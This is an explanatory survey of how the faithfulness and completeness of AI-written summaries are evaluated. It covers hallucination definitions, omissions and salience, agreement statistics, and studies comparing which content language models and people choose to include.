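# Evaluating whether AI summaries are faithful: disagreement over importance, omissions and the limits of spot-checking

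## What counts as a faithful and complete summary

A summary is a short text that stands in for a longer one, its source. *Automatic summarising* (Sparck Jones, 1998) defines summarising as reducing a text by selecting, or generalising on, what is important in it. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write from large collections of text, now do much of this work. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists three systems that condense patient charts for American clinicians, one from the software company Epic and two from the hospitals of Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania.

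An AI summary can fail its reader by including a statement the source doesn't support or by leaving out something the reader needed. Researchers have good methods for finding unsupported statements, but missing content is much harder to find.

### A clinic note and its summary

Suppose a doctor writes a note with ten facts in it:

1. The patient is a 58-year-old woman.
2. She has had a cough and fever for three days.
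3. She has type 2 diabetes.
4. She takes metformin for the diabetes.
5. Penicillin made her throat swell shut in 2019.
6. She stopped smoking ten years ago.
7. Her temperature is 38.4 °C.
8. A chest X-ray shows pneumonia in the right lower lobe.
9. The doctor prescribed doxycycline, an antibiotic, for seven days.
10. She is to have a repeat X-ray in six weeks.

A language model turns the note into four sentences:

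> A 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes came in with three days of cough and fever. A chest X-ray showed pneumonia in the right lower lobe, and her oxygen level was normal. The doctor prescribed a seven-day course of doxycycline. She will have a repeat X-ray in six weeks.

The summary reads well and is mostly right, but it mentions an oxygen level that isn't in the note and leaves out the penicillin reaction. If the doxycycline fails, the next doctor may well prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

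### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it. It is factual if everything in it is true, whether or not the source supports it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a BBC article about the politician Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary correctly dated the election to 2016. The date was factual but unfaithful, because the article gave no year.

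A summary can also be faithful to its source but factually wrong. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents the PDSQI-9, a scoring sheet for clinical summaries, with instructions not to penalise a summary for repeating a clinician's own mistake. If the doctor in the example misread the X-ray and the pneumonia was in the left lung, the summary would repeat the mistake and still be faithful on that point.

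A hallucination is a statement that the source contradicts or does not support. Maynez and colleagues called it intrinsic when the summary misrepresents material from the source, and extrinsic when it adds material from elsewhere. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with an article reporting that the US regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination. A claim that China had begun trials of a COVID vaccine is extrinsic, because the article neither confirms it nor rules it out.

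People disagree about whether a summary is wrong to add true information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions when they improve the summary, because human writers also draw on background knowledge. But their annotators found that over 90% of the additions in the summaries they examined were wrong. The systems that produced those summaries are long obsolete, but someone who has only the summary still cannot tell a true addition from an invented one.

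Hallucinations are harder to define when a summary draws inferences. Maynez and colleagues (2020) did not count a statement as a hallucination if one could infer it from the document. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) defined hallucination more strictly, as information that a rater could not verify in the audio. Resident physicians rated summaries of 31 calls about heart-attack patients. In one call the doctors mentioned cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and the summary named hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver disease causes. Raters marked such inferences as hallucinations even when they were clinically reasonable. The 2020 definition might have allowed the same diagnosis, depending on whether the person making the inference is a layperson or a doctor.

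The meaning of "hallucination" has also broadened. According to Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, early researchers used the word for text unfaithful to a given source, and later ones extended it to falsehoods about the world, failures to follow instructions and faulty logic. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces much of the confusion to definitions that assume some source of truth without naming it. For summarization, it names the source document. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which concerns hospital discharge instructions, instead defines both hallucination and omission against a human-written reference text. A statement can therefore be true to the patient's record and still count as a hallucination because the human writer didn't include it.

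### Omission, salience and coverage

An omission is important content of the source that the summary leaves out. The definition has two parts, and Lin and colleagues give each a formal version. Salience is how important a piece of source content is for a given reader and purpose. They model it as the probability that a clinician would include a sentence's content in the summary, given the whole record. Coverage is how far the summary expresses that content, which they grade 0 (absent), 1 (indirectly reflected) or 2 (directly stated). Their detector then looks for

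omissions = {the K most salient source sentences} ∩ {source sentences with coverage 0}

where K is a number that the user picks (they used 100).

On this scale the patient's temperature scores 1, since the summary mentions a fever without the reading. The metformin, the smoking and the penicillin reaction all score 0, so coverage doesn't distinguish between them. Only salience makes one a dangerous omission and another a sensible cut, and neither the note nor the summary states how salient each fact is.

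A checker can catch the oxygen level by reading the claim in the second sentence, searching the note and finding nothing to support it. The checker doesn't need to decide whether oxygen levels matter. The same checker could go through all four sentences carefully and never notice that the penicillin is missing. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that a missing fact leaves no text in the output to inspect. If the penicillin line were deleted from the note, the source would support the four sentences just as well.

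To find omissions, a reviewer has to go through the source and decide whether each line left out of the summary should have been included. This takes a minute when the source contains ten facts, but the 5,000 hospital admissions that Lin and colleagues studied came to 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per admission.

*Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, notes that omitting a contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) may harm a patient as much as a fabrication would, and clinicians who review AI chart summaries have tended to find more omissions than hallucinations.

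### Precision and recall

Precision and recall, two measures used to evaluate search engines, fit this pair of failures. Faithfulness works like precision, the share of returned results that are relevant. The example summary makes seven claims and the note supports six of them, so its precision is 86%. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) counts sentences instead, which gives three out of four, or 75%. Many studies are stricter and fail the whole summary for one unsupported statement. Completeness works like recall, the share of all relevant results that the search returned. *UniSumEval* defines it as the proportion of a document's key facts that a reader could infer from the summary. It also measures conciseness, the proportion of summary sentences that match at least one key fact.

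A summary can have perfect precision while saying very little, as "A woman visited a clinic" does. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured how model rankings change when recall counts as well. The tests used Formula 1 races, where timing data yield a full list of the checkable facts behind each pit stop or overtaking move. On explanations written in Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of six models, 0.89, but stated only 0.46 of the relevant facts. It came last on the harmonic mean of the two measures, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either one is low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision, 0.82, but came first because its recall was 0.84. The ranking changed with the language, and in English Grok had a recall of 0.84 and ranked first. The precision scores did not reveal the difference in recall. The gaps were not caused by a failure to ask for completeness,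 since the average recall of five of the models fell from 0.60 to 0.47 when Santillana asked them to state every fact the data supported.

The analogy is weaker for recall because its denominator is hard to establish. Precision divides by the number of claims in the summary, which anyone can count, but recall divides by the number of facts that should have been there. Santillana could list those facts because racing data are complete and he had fixed in advance which kinds of fact each explanation ought to contain. Clinic notes don't come with such a list. Lee and colleagues had language models propose key facts and then asked people to confirm that each one was significant. This is a workable substitute, but it still depends on people judging which facts are important.

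### Complete for whom, and at what length

Every summary has to leave something out. The patient notes in the PDSQI-9 study had a median length of 2,971 words, and the AI summaries of them 328.5, about a ninth. Clinicians are just as selective when they write summaries themselves. Lin and colleagues used a language model to compare hospital records with clinicians' summaries of them. The model classified the content of only 5.9% of the source sentences as directly stated in the summaries, 30.5% as indirectly reflected, and the remaining 63.5% as missing. Readers want summaries to be selective. The physicians who rated the summaries of the heart-attack calls complained about some missing details, but often praised the summaries for filtering out talk that the receiving team did not need.

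So a recall figure means little until someone has named the reader. Here is the same four-sentence summary scored for three people with different jobs to do:

| Reader | Facts this reader needs | Facts in the summary | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next doctor to treat her | age and sex, symptoms, diabetes, penicillin reaction, pneumonia, doxycycline, repeat X-ray | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| A pharmacist checking her medicines | diabetes, metformin, penicillin reaction, doxycycline | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
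| A clerk booking the X-ray | age and sex, repeat X-ray | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |

The summary is complete for the clerk. The doctor's recall of 0.86 is misleadingly high, because plain recall gives the penicillin reaction the same weight as the date of the next X-ray.

In 1998, Sparck Jones called the general-purpose summary an *ignis fatuus*, or deceptive goal. She argued that what a summary should contain depends most on the situation in which it will be used, who will read it and what they will use it for. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) observed that researchers had mostly continued without specifying any of these.

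Some more recent instruments take the intended reader into account. The PDSQI-9 separates "pertinent" omissions, which could change what the intended reader does, from "potentially pertinent" ones, where the missing information would only be useful to know. Leaving out a bone-density scan is pertinent if the consultant recommends that the family doctor order it, but only potentially pertinent if the consultant has already ordered it. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) also takes length into account. Its annotators rate, from 1 to 5, how important it is for a summary to answer a given question, assuming a typical reader in the field and limited space. A rating of 2 means "include if there is room".

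### Where research attention has gone

In *Dont ignore omissions!* (February 2026), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter searched the papers of two leading language technology conferences for the words "hallucination" and "omission". At ACL 2025, 96 papers mentioned hallucination and none mentioned omission. At EMNLP 2025, the count was 64 to 1. In an early-2024 archive of the field's papers, the ratio was only about five to one, so the imbalance seems to have grown as language models spread.

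This quick keyword search undercounts, since some papers use other terms. Lee and colleagues, for example, measure missing content but call it completeness. Still, differences in terminology can't explain a gap of 160 papers to 1. Reiter suspects that researchers prefer the problem they already know how to work on, since they can split a text into claims and check each one, whereas finding omissions requires knowledge of the domain and its users' needs.

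### The statistics of agreement and accuracy

Studies of summary quality report their results in a handful of statistics. Two of them grade automatic methods.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty summary a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested hallucination detectors light enough to run on a laptop. The best reached 0.873 on answers to questions, but on summaries every method scored between 0.469 and 0.574, close to guessing. Part of the problem was that the main detector read only the first 800 characters of each document. Feeding it the whole text in pieces raised its AUROC to 0.683.

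A measure that lowers a summary's score for every missing fact also gives lower scores to good summaries, which have to leave facts out. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained a model to judge two texts similar only if nearly all the facts in one were also in the other. It then compared the model's similarity scores for news articles and their summaries with experts' ratings of whether the summaries were consistent with the articles. Rank correlation (Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau) measures whether two sets of scores put items in the same order, from 1 for identical order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for exact reversal. Here it was 0.02, compared with 0.21 for the model before this training.

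The percentage of labels on which two people match overstates their agreement when one label is much more common than the other, because many matches would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two people each label 90 of 100 sentences "supported" and 10 "unsupported", and agree on 88, chance alone would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, so kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. The doctors who rated the heart-attack calls gave identical scores 62% of the time, but their average weighted kappa was only 0.19, on a five-point scale where the mean score was 4.6. James warns that kappa can be low despite high agreement when the labels are this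 lopsided, and that the customary names for its ranges ("moderate", "substantial") have no universally accepted cut-offs.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so again 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. According to *Rating Roulette* (2025), it works for any number of raters and any kind of scale, and it tolerates missing ratings. Its values can't be compared directly with those of other reliability measures. When physicians scored summaries with the PDSQI-9, alpha was 0.575, while the intraclass correlation, another common measure, was 0.867. The version of the intraclass correlation used there measures the reliability of the average of all the raters' scores, and averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between individual doctors.

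## How far people and models agree on what is important

To measure recall, someone has to decide which facts the summary should contain. Since 1961, researchers have been testing whether different people make the same choices. They usually give several people the same text, ask each of them to mark the sentences that belong in a summary, and count the matches. People agree more than chance would predict, but their agreement is rarely high enough for one person's choices to serve as the correct answer.

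### Marking the important sentences

Early programs for writing abstracts counted how often each word occurred in an article and extracted the sentences that contained the most frequent words. *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (Rath, Resnick and Savage, 1961) compared several such methods with people doing the same job. The programs differed very little in the sentences they chose. People differed far more, though less than if they had chosen at random, and they agreed very little with the programs.

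In a companion paper, *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, Resnick (1961) found that people's selections were inconsistent, both from person to person and when the same person chose again. He concluded that an article probably has no single set of representative sentences, and that many different sets may represent it equally well.

Later studies measured the disagreement. For *Gold Standard Online Debates Summaries and First Experiments Towards Automatic Summarization*, Sanchan, Aker and Bontcheva (2017) recruited 22 people to summarize 341 forum comments about global warming. Five people worked on each comment, and each could mark at most a fifth of its sentences. Their agreement was 0.28 by Cohen's kappa and 0.27 by Krippendorff's alpha. Forum comments are not unusually hard to agree on, since the earlier studies they cite had kappas of 0.20 to 0.50 for news and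 0.10 to 0.35 for transcripts of conversations.

In *ASPECTNEWS*, Ahuja, Xu and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to select from the first ten sentences of news stories about earthquakes and fraud, with a stated purpose such as learning about recovery and aid after an earthquake. Of the sentences that at least one worker selected, all five workers selected only 6.8%, and a single worker selected 19.6%. If each worker had picked three of the ten sentences at random, those figures would have been about 0.3% and 43%. The workers therefore shared some idea of what mattered, but there were very few sentences that they all selected. Ahuja and colleagues scored systems against the fraction of workers who had picked each sentence, instead of building a consensus summary.

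### Counting mentions across five summaries

Zeldes and Lin (2025), in *What makes an entity salient in discourse?*, measure an entity's salience by collecting five summaries of a document and counting how many mention it. An entity is a person, place, object or abstract thing, and its score ranges from 0 to 5. They use this count instead of direct ratings of importance, which they argue diverge because raters differ in their prior knowledge, biases and idea of importance. Annotators only have to decide whether a summary mentions the entity, and on 3,283 entities they agreed with a kappa of 0.98.

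That figure measures agreement about what the summaries contain. The writers still differed about what to include, and counting how many of them included each content unit gives a scale of importance. Methods that compare AI summaries with human-written ones weight content units in much the same way.

*Not Worth Mentioning?* (Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine, 2026) reports a pilot study that applied the method to 3,779 propositions, which are roughly clauses, from 32 documents in 16 genres, including court transcripts, letters and travel guides. Most entities had appeared in no summary, and the next largest group had appeared in all five. By contrast, among the propositions that appeared in any summary, the largest group appeared in just one. Writers mostly agreed on who and what a text was about but chose different statements to include. Five doctors summarizing the clinic note would presumably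 all mention the patient and her pneumonia, but might well disagree about whether to include the smoking.

By a rough estimate from the same data, the five writers' choices were slightly closer to independent than to identical. About 90% of propositions are missing from any one summary, and 72% are missing from all five. The second figure would also be 90% if the writers had made identical choices, and 0.9⁵, or 59%, if they had chosen independently.

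Features of the text did little to predict which propositions appeared in summaries. Zeldes and colleagues built a statistical model from each proposition's position, length and role in the document's structure. It correctly predicted whether a proposition would appear in any summary 73.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% for always guessing "no".

### Disagreement that is mostly noise

People can have the same priorities and still produce a low kappa, because two sentences may make the same point. One six-sentence comment in the global warming corpus opens by denying that global warming is fictitious and closes by affirming that it is true. Annotators could mark only one sentence, so two people who saw the same main point could mark different sentences and be scored as disagreeing.

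Sanchan and colleagues blamed much of their low agreement on annotators choosing different sentences that meant the same thing. They recalculated it, counting two sentences as the same when software rated their meanings as similar enough. According to their text, kappa rose to 0.36 and alpha to 0.48, but their table gives 0.38 and 0.40. Paraphrases can hardly be the reason for the increase, because the table shows the same kappa of 0.38 at the strictest setting, where only a perfect similarity score counts as a match.

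Zeldes and colleagues have cleaner evidence. Kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.84 when they let annotators pick either of two propositions with the same information. But their annotators were matching propositions to a finished summary, not judging importance. Interchangeable content does cause some disagreement, but neither study shows that it is the main cause.

People can also agree on the order of importance but differ on how much to include. In pilot studies for *ASPECTNEWS*, workers were often unsure how notable a piece of information had to be to be included. Suppose two doctors rank the ten facts in the clinic note in the same order, but one keeps the top five and the other the top eight. They make the same choice on seven of the ten facts. Chance alone would produce agreement on half of them (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), so their kappa is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, even though they agree on the relative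 importance of every fact.

A fixed length solves the cut-off problem, but it forces people to choose between items of nearly equal importance, and how much they disagree then depends on the length. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues measured this with language models in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*. They had each model summarize the same documents several times at lengths from 10 to 200 words. Repeated summaries by the same model matched slightly less well as the length grew. The researchers suspect that every document has some moderately important content, which a model includes only some of the time when there is room. Different models agreed most in 50-word summaries of clinical trial reports and 100-word summaries of literature reviews, so an agreement figure from one length may not hold at another.

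Researchers can reduce all this noise, and the inconsistency Resnick found within individuals, by merging duplicates, asking for graded ratings and recruiting more people.

### Disagreement that reflects real differences

Ahuja and colleagues measured how much the reader's purpose changes the choice of content. They compared the three sentences that workers chose most often for a given purpose with the sentences that best matched the news outlet's general summary. The overlap (sentences in both sets divided by sentences in either) was between 0.20 and 0.27. If each set has three sentences, sharing one of them gives 0.20. The two sets were identical for only 1–2% of articles. Workers also disagreed with each other when given the same purpose and instructions, with all five agreeing on only 6.8% of the selected sentences.

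Some of the remaining disagreement comes from stable personal interests. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Personal Salience*, studied people who highlight web articles with a tool made by Glasp, their employer. They first tried to predict which sentences a reader would highlight, scoring each prediction by average precision, which is 1 when a ranking puts all of the reader's highlights first. Other readers' highlights were the best guide, scoring 0.321. A profile of the reader's own past highlights scored 0.172, barely better than a different reader's profile at 0.155. Readers therefore largely agree on what stands out in an article.

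They then looked only at passages that at least one person had highlighted, and tried to predict which of them a particular reader had highlighted. Predictions based on the reader's own history scored 0.397, those based on another reader's history scored 0.254, and those based on popularity scored worse than chance. Most of the advantage of using the reader's own history came from topics the reader consistently cared about. That advantage was about eight times smaller when the other reader had very similar interests. Random inconsistency can't explain these preferences, because the reader's past behaviour predicts them. People can highlight as much as they like, but a summary has to leave out most of the noteworthy passages, so these personal differences may matter even more in summaries.

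Experts in the same field also disagree about what a reader needs. Trienes and colleagues asked 18 experts to rate the importance of questions from 1 to 5. Physicians rated questions about clinical trials, astronomers about the discussion sections of astrophysics papers, and graduate students about meetings and about literature reviews in computational linguistics. The average correlation between two raters was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for trials, where conventions about what to report are probably firmer. It was only 0.26 for the literature reviews and 0.16 for astrophysics.

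The experts' written reasons suggest that they had thought about their ratings. One physician rated the selection of trial participants 1 because the procedure is fairly standard, while another rated it 4 because readers need it to judge whether the study is valid. Five astronomers rated a study's challenges and limitations 1, 1, 5, 2 and 4, so the average of 2.6 doesn't reflect any of their opinions. One of those who gave a 1 thought that only someone reading the full paper would want such detail, and the one who gave a 5 considered it the main substance of a discussion section. Some astronomers rated a study's broader context 1, partly because they thought experts would fill it in for themselves.

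That last answer suggests that expertise changes what a person wants from a summary, and medicine provides some further evidence. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) studied only one specialty because their earlier work had found low agreement among clinicians, perhaps because of differences between specialties. Their ten specialists scored summaries for correctness, completeness and conciseness, but in free comments they also valued drug doses, good references and the synthesis of several studies. However, none of these projects gave the same text to experts and beginners, so the size of the effect is unknown.

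Recruiting more people makes the average more precise but doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. For a mixed group of readers, the average may describe a summary that nobody wanted.

### What language models keep

A person can explain why a sentence matters. A language model's explanation may have little to do with what it puts in a summary, so Trienes and colleagues inferred importance from behaviour. They assumed that a model short of space drops the least important content first. Whatever is still there at 10 words must then rank above content that appears only at 200. They tested 13 models, the most capable of which was GPT-4o, on 581 documents in the four genres that the experts rated. The procedure had four steps:

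1. Each model summarized each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words.
2. GPT-4o proposed questions that summaries in the genre tend to answer, such as what intervention a trial used. The researchers grouped and merged these into 10 to 21 questions per genre.
3. A smaller model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves.
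4. An automatic checker determined which of those claims each summary supported.

The score for a question is its answerability:

answerability = claims in the full answer that the summary supports ÷ all claims in the full answer

In the clinic note, the full answer to "What did the doctor prescribe?" contains two claims, that the doctor prescribed doxycycline and that the course lasts seven days. A ten-word summary might read "Woman, 58, has pneumonia; doctor prescribed doxycycline and repeat X-ray." This supports only the first claim, so the question's answerability is 0.5. For a question about allergies, answerability is 0 because the summary doesn't mention them.

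These scores, averaged over many documents, formed a clear hierarchy. Even 10-word summaries included the focus of a trial and the condition it treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. How often the trial reports mentioned a topic did not explain this order. For example, only 26% of the reports mentioned adverse effects, but the summaries of those reports covered them fairly consistently.

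When the researchers repeated the summaries five times, each model's ranking of the questions was almost unchanged, with an average correlation of 0.98. But a baseline that selected text at random scored 0.92, because averaging over a hundred or so documents makes almost any procedure look stable. A stricter test measured whether repeated summaries of the same document contained the same atomic claims, and Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.75 to 0.80. The models were still far more consistent than the people in any of the sentence-marking studies.

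The models' rankings had much less in common with the experts' ratings:

| Genre | Experts with one another | What models kept, with experts | Random text, with experts | Models' stated ratings, with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Literature reviews | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
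| Average | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The average correlation between what models kept and what experts rated as important was 0.24, hardly better than for random text. But the average correlation among the experts themselves was only 0.37, and in astrophysics the models agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another. We can learn little about the models from a low score in astrophysics, because the experts had no common opinion for them to match.

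Meetings are the best test because the experts agreed most about them. The systems' average score of 0.31 for this genre is misleading. The four language models the paper lists individually scored between 0.51 and 0.59, close to the experts' 0.60, so other systems must have scored far lower. On clinical trials, where the experts also agreed reasonably well, every language model listed scored between 0.24 and 0.34, at best barely above the random baseline.

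A physician who relies on model summaries of trials could miss information that physicians consider important. All three physicians gave the statistical results the top rating of 5, but the emphasis on them in the model summaries corresponded to a 2.5. The study's implications and recommendations had an average rating of 2.0 from the physicians, but the emphasis on them in the summaries corresponded to a 4.6. One physician thought that readers should draw such conclusions themselves.

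Trienes and colleagues also asked the models to rate the questions directly. These ratings correlated only 0.33 on average with what the same models kept in their summaries, and the highest correlation for any model was 0.56. GPT-4o's ratings correlated 0.53 with the experts' ratings, while what it kept in its summaries correlated 0.25. So a model may sensibly describe what matters in a trial report and then write a summary with other priorities. The researchers advise users to state their priorities in the prompt.

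They also warn against treating the experts' ratings as a gold standard. The ratings record what the experts perceive as important, but the experts might include different information if they had to write the summary. They rated general kinds of question rather than facts in a particular document, and each correlation is based on at most 21 questions. The study provides much stronger evidence that models are consistent than that they are wrong.

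### Relevance to a medical question

Judging importance is easier when the text has to answer one specific question, and researchers can also test how good the judgements are. In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked 36 physician trainees to answer 1,300 exam-style questions between them, each with a description of a patient, and to label every sentence of the description as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. At least three trainees worked on each question, and the researchers counted labels only from those who had answered it correctly.

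The researchers then compared the trainees' majority labels with those of four language models. GPT-4o labelled the sentences itself and matched the majority 47.7% of the time. For the three open models, the researchers estimated which sentences influenced each model's answer. Llama-70B matched best, at 65.9%, and the other two scored 44.9% and 56.2%. The two methods measure different things, so GPT-4o's lower score doesn't show that it was worse than Llama-70B at judging importance. Some models gave weight to extreme laboratory values that were irrelevant to the question, and some missed subtle clues that the trainees had marked.

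Hao and colleagues then deleted the sentences the trainees had rated irrelevant or of low relevance. Most of the models answered more accurately without them, and so did trainees. The labels therefore captured something useful about the cases, beyond the trainees' opinions. Studies of general-purpose summaries have no such test, because nobody has specified what the reader will use the summary for.

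### Evidence from newer models

Researchers have since extended the work on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to other models and texts. In *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated 274,330 summaries with seven models, at ten lengths from 10 to 100 words. They scored each word by the share of a document's ten summaries that contained it. The models' scores were broadly similar to one another and sharply different from those of older methods such as counting words. Scores based on human summaries fell between the two. Models from the same developer resembled each other most, which Trienes and colleagues had not found consistently. Scoring individual words is crude because a paraphrase looks like a different choice. Most of the seven models were also small.

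In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested larger and more recent models on 150 novels. They used a language model to match each sentence of a plot summary to the chapters it described, then compared summaries by nine models with those on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, but seven of the nine models gave noticeably more space to the later parts. This tendency grew with model size and was stronger when the prompt included the whole novel than when it gave only the title and author. On a scale where 0 is even coverage and negative values mean more weight on the second half, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from rival companies, both scored −0.19, while the Wikipedia summaries scored −0.06.

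GPT 5.4's summaries skipped 17% of chapters, compared with 22% for those by Wikipedia editors. A check for missing chapters would have rated GPT 5.4 higher but would not have detected the difference in emphasis between them.

The strongest evidence that newer models match human judgement comes from web highlights. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, asked models to rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance and kept the top fifth. At least 12 people had highlighted each document. Readers tend to highlight early and long sentences, so a program could pick popular sentences without understanding them. The researchers therefore compared each popular sentence with less popular ones of similar length from the same part of the document. GPT-5.4's top fifth included 38.4% of the popular sentences and 19.9% of the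 comparable ones.

For comparison, the researchers scored individual readers in the same way on the 92 documents that allowed it. The score was the difference between the two shares, averaged over documents. One human reader scored 0.182, GPT-5.4 scored 0.184 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.230, though the uncertainty ranges of all three overlap. By this measure, current models predict what a crowd will highlight about as well as one of its members does. A word-counting method from 1958 scored 0.088 on the full set of documents, about half of GPT-5.4's score. Word counts are also fairly effective in hospital records. Lin and colleagues found that a simple vocabulary model identified the sentences clinicians would summarize with an AUROC of 0.767, against 0.806 for GPT-5-mini.

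Nakayashiki and Watanabe acknowledge that their result seems to conflict with the weak correlations of 2025 but do not resolve the conflict. Their readers highlighted pages for their own use, whereas the earlier experts rated abstract questions. Nakayashiki and Watanabe also asked the models for an explicit ranking and did not examine summaries. The score halved when they asked the models which sentences a typical reader would highlight instead of which were important to keep.

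The difference between ranking and summarizing may explain much of the conflict. GPT-4o matched the experts about twice as well when it rated importance directly as when it wrote summaries. If newer models have the same gap, they may judge importance well and still leave important things out of their summaries. Matching one reader is also a modest standard when readers agree so little with each other. GPT-5.4 still dropped more than 60% of the sentences that the crowd had favoured.

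Researchers have begun to apply the length test to other kinds of text. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) uses it to compare which arguments different models retain when they answer contested questions.

### Why agreement between models proves little

Someone who doubts a summary can generate it again, or ask a second model for another, and see whether the same content comes back. If it does, the choice of content was stable, but not necessarily right. The value of the check depends on how independent the models are.

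Suppose each of five models has a one in five chance of leaving the penicillin reaction out of the clinic summary. If their choices are independent, all five will leave it out one time in 3,125, so a reader who sees no allergy in any of the five summaries can be fairly confident that there was none to report. If all five select content in the same way, they will leave it out together one time in five, and reading all five summaries is no more informative than reading one.

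Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, but the studies above give good reason to doubt that they are independent. Models from different companies keep similar content and favour the same end of a novel. On the highlighted web pages, the sentences chosen by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had an average overlap of 0.455, compared with 0.121 for random sets of the same size. Some of that overlap reflects good selection, because both models were also picking sentences that people liked. Agreement between models is therefore only weak evidence that they kept the right content.

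The problem also affects research data. In the corpus that Zeldes and Lin used, 191 of the 281 documents have one summary by a person and four by language models. An entity may score 4 because four writers independently found it important, or because the four models share a habit of mentioning that kind of entity.

Models can even agree on a selection of content that they would rate lower than a human's. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human-written summaries had win rates of 0.70 to 0.95 against those of five language models. Human evaluators rated the human-written summaries higher for informativeness, and so did all five models when prompted to grade the summaries as LLM judges.

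## Comparing a summary with human-written ones

People summarizing the same source choose different content, but their choices overlap. An evaluator can therefore compare an AI summary with human-written summaries of the same source, called reference summaries. This can reveal omissions, because each reference shows what one person thought mattered. The evaluator has to recognize the same content when it is worded differently and decide what to do when the references disagree.

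### Counting shared words

The most common tool for the comparison is ROUGE, a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Recall is the number of matches divided by the length of the human-written reference, and precision is the number of matches divided by the length of the candidate summary. Researchers often report the harmonic mean of the two. *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of the 21 papers at the ACL 2024 conference with "summarization" in their titles used ROUGE.

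ROUGE compares wording, which is a poor guide to meaning in a single sentence. Suppose a reference summary of the clinic note contains "She is allergic to penicillin". The accurate paraphrase "Penicillin made her throat swell shut" shares only one word with it, so its ROUGE-1 F1 score is 2 × 1/(5 + 6), or 0.18. "She is not allergic to penicillin" is a dangerous error, but it shares five words and scores 2 × 5/(5 + 6), or 0.91.

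### What happens when the reference changes

Better matching would not help if a summary's score depended mainly on who wrote the reference. *A Comparison of Rankings Produced by Summarization Evaluation Measures* (Donaway, Drummey and Mather, 2000) tested this on 15 newspaper articles. Four judges picked the sentences that would make an ideal summary of each article. The researchers scored every three-sentence extract by its recall of one judge's sentences. The top-scoring extracts averaged over 75% against that judge's sentences, but just over 25% against a second judge's.

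Some judges picked different sentences with much the same content, but others disagreed on an article's main subject. For an article on the film *The Prince of Tides*, two selections focused on the violin playing and another on the studio's decision to delay the release.

The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly evaluation of summarization systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started in 2001, had the same difficulty. Its judges compared meaning instead of words. Software split one reference summary into units about a clause long, and a judge decided how much of each unit the candidate summary expressed. The candidate's coverage score was the average over the units.

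*The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* (Harman and Over, 2004) reported how much these scores depended on the people involved. In the 2001 evaluation, one judge scored the same summaries against references by two different writers. The average gap between the two scores was 48% of the higher score for 50-word summaries and 43% for 200-word ones. In 2002, three judges scored the same summaries against the same reference, and their highest and lowest scores differed by 48% and 37% at the same two lengths. So people disagreed about which content belonged in a summary and about whether a summary expressed a given piece of content.

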